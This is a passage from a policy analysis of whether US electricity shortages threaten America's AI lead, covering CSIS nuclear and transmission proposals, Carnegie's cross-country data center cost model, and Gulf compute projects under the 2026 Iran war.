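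The new wording in the plan supports Ma's point, though the map alone does not prove it, since these regions also offer cool weather and open land. If Ma is right, some of China's data centers will go where the power sector needs customers, which may not be where AI developers need compute. Zhao and colleagues report that some centers have run at only 10 to 20 percent of capacity for years. Sending a large training dataset from east to west over the network could take months, so companies sometimes move hard drives by road or rail. Services that must answer users instantly mostly have to stay near the eastern cities, except in places like Ulanqab, 300 kilometres from Beijing, where the fiber connection is fast enough for real-time work.

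This surplus has not put Chinese AI ahead of American AI. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put Chinese companies about six months behind the frontier at the start of 2026, and the best Chinese models still trailed by some months late in the year. The United States has also kept building data centers on grids with little spare capacity. Goldman Sachs counts 8.5 GW of new data center capacity in 2025, up from 6.4 GW in 2024, and names shortages of labour and equipment as the most common causes of delay. It expects power to constrain construction more in the future, and thinks grid operators in the Mid-Atlantic, the Mid-Continent and the Northwest may have to turn some data centers away.

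The evidence so far suggests that spare power has not made up for China's shortage of chips, but would let China expand quickly if better domestic factories or looser export controls eased that shortage. Elon Musk made a similar point at Davos in January 2026, predicting that companies would soon produce more chips than they could turn on, "except for China". Until China's chip shortage eases, export controls probably protect the US lead more than new power plants do. OpenAI, which paid for the March 2025 papers, goes further, warning that the US cannot keep its advantage while an "electron gap" with China persists.

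### The response Majkut and his co-authors propose

*Bottleneck* calls for the United States to seek "global dominance in electricity supply", comparable to its position in oil and gas. It forecasts that gas, solar and batteries will meet most new demand until 2030, and proposes nuclear power and long-distance transmission after that.

Their main proposal is for the Department of Energy to sign a contract to buy power from a reactor before it is built. The developer could use that contract to borrow money and attract other customers, and the government would sell its share to technology companies or utilities as they came forward. They want such contracts to support 10 GW of reactors under construction by 2030, a target Majkut repeats in his own chapter without the date.

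They would also fund "nuclear computation hubs", each pairing a 2 GW data center with at least 2 GW of reactors. States would apply together with a data center company and a power company. The winners would get federal loan guarantees, grants for early site work, faster permits and help paying for transmission lines. Gas, solar or other plants would power the data center until the reactors were ready.

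Majkut argues that states spend too little on transmission lines between regions because much of the benefit goes to their neighbours. He proposes that the federal government help pay for these lines and let a single federal agency approve their routes, as one already does for interstate gas pipelines. The Bottleneck paper proposes reserving the fastest permits and federal money for lines and pipelines of national strategic value, including connections between Northern Virginia and power plants in Pennsylvania.

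The obvious objection to building new nuclear plants is cost. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost $32 billion, including $18 billion in overruns. Together they produce a little over 2 GW, so 10 GW at the same price would cost around $145 billion. The head of Entergy, a utility that already runs several reactors, said the cost of a new plant could exceed the company's entire balance sheet.

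The authors reply that the next reactors should cost less because the industry has learned from Vogtle. They cite Stephen Kuczynski, who oversaw the project's completion and calls the construction risk "exaggerated". Majkut adds that strong demand would make the government's share easy to resell, and that a 10 GW program would rebuild the workforce and supply chain. China's record gives this some support. Ten gigawatts is about nine Vogtle-type reactors, the size of one Chinese batch.

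But the purchase contracts do not cover cost overruns, the risk that worries utilities most. The authors specify that the government should pay market rates and not insure developers against overruns. This protects taxpayers, but a developer whose reactor costs twice the budget would still have to find the extra money. The contracts mainly guarantee a buyer, and technology companies are already eager to buy. The loan guarantees for the hubs would do more, because they move some of the risk of a failed project to the government.

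The proposed reactor program also falls well short of dominance in timing and scale. The paper estimates that a large reactor takes at least six years to build, so the program would add no power before the early 2030s. China is already building 38.9 GW of reactors, almost four times as much as the program proposes. Any faster US expansion would rely partly on Chinese equipment, since China supplies more than half of US imports of grid batteries and low-voltage transformers, according to USCC.

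Washington has since adopted parts of this agenda. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set a goal of ten large reactors under construction by 2030, close to a proposal CSIS had published two months earlier. But developers cannot borrow against a goal as they could against a purchase contract. The tax law that Congress passed that summer keeps subsidies for nuclear power into the 2030s but, as Majkut notes, rapidly phases them out for wind and solar. Those two sources make up 65 percent of the capacity US developers planned for 2026, so the law supports the agenda's plans for the 2030s but undermines its plans for this decade.

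## Whether scarce US power would move AI computing abroad

A power shortage could also weaken the US lead without China building anything. Companies that cannot get electricity at home could put their data centers in other countries, whose governments would then have some control over the compute.

Majkut and his co-authors argue only briefly that scarce US power would move AI computing abroad. In CSIS's Bottleneck paper, they write that data center development abroad is "increasingly likely to flow" to countries that already have nuclear power or are adding to it, such as China, France, Japan and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). They add that the UAE's large reactors are already attracting investment from hyperscalers. CSIS's Full Stack piece presents the same four countries as competitors for compute. France hopes to attract data centers with surplus nuclear power, Japan with idled reactors,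 and the UAE with special economic zones as well as nuclear power.

The Bottleneck sentence may predict only which foreign countries will attract data centers, not that American projects will leave. Majkut comes closer to predicting that they will leave in his Aspen chapter, which he wrote alone. He warns that if energy is too expensive, too scarce or too slow to build, "we may risk losing out on investments" in new factories and technologies to "more-competitive jurisdictions". This warning is hedged and concerns investment in general. The same part of the chapter opens by quoting Energy Secretary Chris Wright's blunter claim that high energy prices send manufacturing "mostly to China".

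### Two measures from January 2025

The Biden administration tried to keep data centers in the United States with two measures on consecutive days. The first, the AI diffusion rule, was an export control that made building abroad harder by basing each country's access to advanced chips partly on its security ties with the United States. The second, the infrastructure order of 14 January, aimed to speed up domestic construction. It required the Departments of Energy and Defense to choose at least three sites each on federal land, where companies could build large data centers with new clean power and avoid state and local permits.

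Gregory Allen, not Majkut, connected the two on CSIS's January podcast, calling them a "one-two punch" and arguing that discouraging construction abroad makes sense only if companies can get power at home. Majkut explained how the order would work. He saw a "near zero" chance that the government would be carrying it out as written a year later, but thought the Trump administration might keep many of its mechanisms. Two months later, Bottleneck, which Majkut co-wrote, proposed dropping the order's clean-power requirement so that developers could use gas.

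The Trump administration rescinded the diffusion rule in 2025, as Mona Yacoubian and Sam Zabin of CSIS's Middle East program note in *If Compute is the New Oil*, written shortly before the Iran war of 2026. That made it easier for American companies to build abroad, regardless of the state of the US grid. Any growth in Gulf computing since then could therefore be due as much to looser chip rules as to scarce American power.

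### How a data center would end up abroad

The offshoring argument depends on several steps happening in order, and it could fail at any of them. First, a developer has money and chips ready but faces a long wait for power in the United States. Another country then offers power sooner, and perhaps money too. Washington licenses the export of the chips, and the data center then runs under the other country's laws.

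A developer facing a long wait for a grid connection can often move to another state or generate its own power, as many have done. The clearest case of a grid queue pushing data centers across a border is in Europe. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reports that some developers are turning to Belgium because of the backlog in Germany. An American developer can usually go to Texas instead. But legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers, and foreign sites would become more attractive if enough states passed such laws.

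A delay at one data center may not leave its chips idle. Chips usually arrive near the end of construction and are still scarce, so the company can send them to another site, which does not have to be abroad.

The host country also needs power to spare. The UAE can order its state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority, which the US government cannot easily do. But the six Gulf monarchies together generated just over 800 TWh in 2023, less than a fifth of the US total. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the UAE's planned 5 GW campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. A constant 5 GW load would be about 1 percent of US consumption.

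Countries with nuclear power can still be slow to bring data centers online. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center in South Korea, which has a large nuclear fleet, takes 40 months to go from project approval to first operation. In Japan's Kanto region, which includes Tokyo, the wait for a grid connection is more than five years. Finland is among the faster countries, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues credit to its permitting system and large supply of wind power.

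A power shortage might make companies want to move computing abroad, but they could not take the most advanced American chips with them without an export licence from the US government. That requirement largely rules out China, the first country on the Bottleneck list, as a host for those chips. In late 2025 the government approved chip exports to two state-backed Gulf companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia, but only if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

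Even then, an American company might own and run the data center. Yacoubian and Zabin describe Gulf proposals for "digital embassies", which would let foreign governments and firms keep their data under their own laws. Such arrangements would reduce the loss of control but not eliminate it, because the host country could still tax and inspect the site and regulate its use.

### What a year's delay costs

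A large data center's power bill is high enough that a company might consider moving abroad to reduce it. A 1 GW data center running at full power all year would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At $84 per megawatt-hour, the US industrial price in Majkut's chapter, that would cost about $740 million.

Allen said on the podcast that the chips for such a site would cost $20 billion, which now looks low. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), puts the cost of a 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi at $30 billion. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use estimates that computing equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of building an AI data center, which would be $21 billion to $24 billion for the Abu Dhabi cluster. They also cite an investment firm's estimate that the yearly write-off on this equipment is about seven times the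 electricity bill. Five years of write-offs at that rate would total about $26 billion.

The example therefore uses $25 billion, or $5 billion a year over five years. If the equipment sits idle for a year while the site waits for power, the owner loses $5 billion, almost seven times the annual power bill. Free electricity for all five years would save only $3.7 billion, less than the delay would cost. A company that could open a year sooner abroad could pay more than twice the US price for power and still be better off, if its other costs were the same.

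Companies therefore have a strong reason to move AI computing abroad if they can get electricity sooner there, but only a weak one if it is merely cheaper. Majkut's evidence on manufacturing also suggests that price is a weak reason. He reports that a 50 percent fall in US natural gas prices between 2007 and 2012 raised manufacturing employment by only 0.6 percent, and by up to 2 percent in the industries that use gas most directly. Energy exceeds 10 percent of input costs in only a few industries, such as metals, chemicals, paper and cement. Fuel is also less than 40 percent of the cost of electricity, so halving the gas price lowers power prices by only about 20 percent.

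Data centers should respond even less to power prices, since power is about 5 percent of their cost. In Majkut's figures for June 2022, industrial users in France and Japan, two of the rivals on the Bottleneck list, paid $148 and $163 per megawatt-hour, far more than users in the United States. The manufacturing studies are evidence against Majkut's warning about high prices, but they did not measure the effect of waiting years for a connection, so they don't test his warning about slow construction.

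### Carnegie's comparison of ten countries

The example assumes that the company has already bought its chips. If it buys them later, the main effect is that its income starts a year late. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled this more carefully. They estimated the lifetime value of the same 100 MW data center in ten countries, counting construction, equipment, power, taxes and revenue over twelve years, plus what the business would be worth afterwards. They assumed the company would replace the chips every four years, and they discounted future income by about 6 percent a year. For each country they averaged two cases, in which the site either waits for the grid or starts on its own gas generators.

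A one-year delay cost the US data center $543 million, more than 5 percent of its roughly $10 billion value. Doubling the price of electricity cost it $441 million. According to the paper, the economics are similar for a 1 GW site, which would put the cost of the delay at around $5.4 billion. This is close to the figure in the simplified example, although the two calculations measure different losses.

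The UAE ranked first, with a value 3.5 percent above that of the second-place United States. A project takes an estimated 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Speeding up US projects by nine months would put the United States first, while an extra year's delay would drop it to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. France, the nuclear power on the Bottleneck list that seems the easiest choice for an American company, ranks below all of these.

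The model is good evidence that delays matter, because a year's delay has a much larger effect than most other costs. It is weaker evidence that the UAE is faster than the United States. The 22-month estimate depends heavily on Epoch AI's forecast for a single unfinished project, and the authors have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States, so a two-month difference could easily disappear. They also assume that a data center earns the same revenue everywhere, but a 5 percent rise in revenue would add 8.5 percent to its value, more than twice the UAE's advantage.

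### The Gulf projects

Stargate UAE, an unfinished 1 GW cluster in Abu Dhabi, is the first phase of a 5 GW campus. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the campus in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), during President Trump's visit that May. G42 leads the project with American partners including OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. In return for access to American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States.

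Little or none of this capacity was running by late 2026, though the first 200 MW was due that year. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* still described it as "expected to operate in 2026". On 17 November, a press release on IT Business Net, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), said it was "supposed to be live this year". An opening by March 2027 would still fit the 22-month estimate, so the project is not necessarily slow.

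The amounts are small compared with American construction. The United States added 8.5 GW of data centers in 2025, by Goldman Sachs' count. The first 200 MW is about 2 percent of that, and even the whole campus would be smaller than that year's additions. Humain plans more than 6 GW in Saudi Arabia, most of it also still to be built.

It is also unclear how much of this computing would otherwise have gone to the United States. The UAE wants an AI industry to reduce its dependence on oil, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the cluster will be able to serve every government agency and business in the country. Some of the demand is therefore local, but G42's chief executive also hopes to sell AI services abroad, which could compete with those from American data centers. The deal is evidence that a Gulf state can attract American technology companies, but not that a lack of power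 drove them out of the United States.

### The 2026 strikes

War has since made the Gulf a riskier place to build. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The Straits Times reports that the attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March, and that the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

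Energy supplies are also vulnerable to attack. A drone attack in March stopped operations at the UAE's Shah gas field, according to a Reuters report that Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite. The UAE depends heavily on gas for its electricity, so an attacker could interrupt a data center's power without hitting the building.

The main ranking in the Carnegie model leaves out the war, but the authors tested two scenarios:

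| Scenario | Construction delay | Rise in building costs, excluding computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, as a share of construction cost | UAE value compared with US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Prolonged war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

Even a short war would remove the UAE's advantage, and a prolonged one would put it sixth. The authors may have assumed insurance costs that are too low. They cite an estimate that Gulf war insurance rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. If that price is for a year, it is five times the rate in their worse scenario. At that rate, insuring the full $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE would cost $1.5 billion a year, about twice the power bill in the earlier example. Insurers have also reduced how much they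 will cover, though some measures of financial risk in the Gulf have since stabilised.

Investors have not abandoned the region, and so far the war seems to have changed designs and raised costs more than it has stopped projects. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the UAE was revising the campus. Four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country, and officials were considering air defenses and underground buildings. The first phase was due to continue with some changes, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (الاقتصادية, 2026) reported that month that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors and that the company said its plans were on schedule. However, G42 and Humain both need outside partners, so they have good reason to sound confident.

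### Loss or gain for the United States

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that if the Gulf sites do open on a large scale, relying on them too heavily would be a mistake. Whoever hosts compute can tax it, set rules for it and, in a crisis, threaten to cut it off. They compare this power to that of oil exporters, and think even a single-digit share of the world's supply might be enough to do real harm. They also worry about Gulf governments' close ties to China and their interest in using AI for surveillance.

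The comparison with oil has limits because oil is useful without further help from the seller, while a data center needs new chips every few years and regular updates to its AI models. A Gulf government that cut off American customers would put its next chip shipment at risk. Physical attack is harder to guard against, because Washington cannot deter Iran with export licenses.

Yacoubian and Zabin give more weight to the benefits. Gulf states offer money and energy, and could spread American technology to Africa and the rest of the Middle East, where China has had the advantage. If Washington refused to sell them chips, they could turn to Chinese suppliers, who face fewer export restrictions. American pressure has already led G42 to give up its Chinese technology.

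The threat to buy Chinese is weaker for chips than for other parts of AI. China can supply AI models more easily than chips, since many of its best models are free to download. By an estimate in the Carnegie paper, its production of AI chips in 2025 was only 1 to 4 percent of the American total. Its own data centers are short of chips, so it could hardly equip several gigawatts of data centers in the Gulf. Washington therefore has room to set strict conditions on chip sales, including checks that the chips do not end up in China. Yacoubian and Zabin also worry about chips reaching China, and their case for the partnership does not depend on unconditional sales.

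Phillips-Robins and colleagues would prefer that computing leaving the United States go to democratic allies, and suggest export rules that favour them, perhaps negotiated with those allies. Phillips-Robins advised the commerce secretary in the administration that wrote the diffusion rule, and the proposal resembles that rule. Its main drawback is that most of the allies in the model build more slowly than the UAE or the United States. Canada and Finland are the best candidates, because they rank just behind the United States and are much farther from Iran's missiles than the UAE is.
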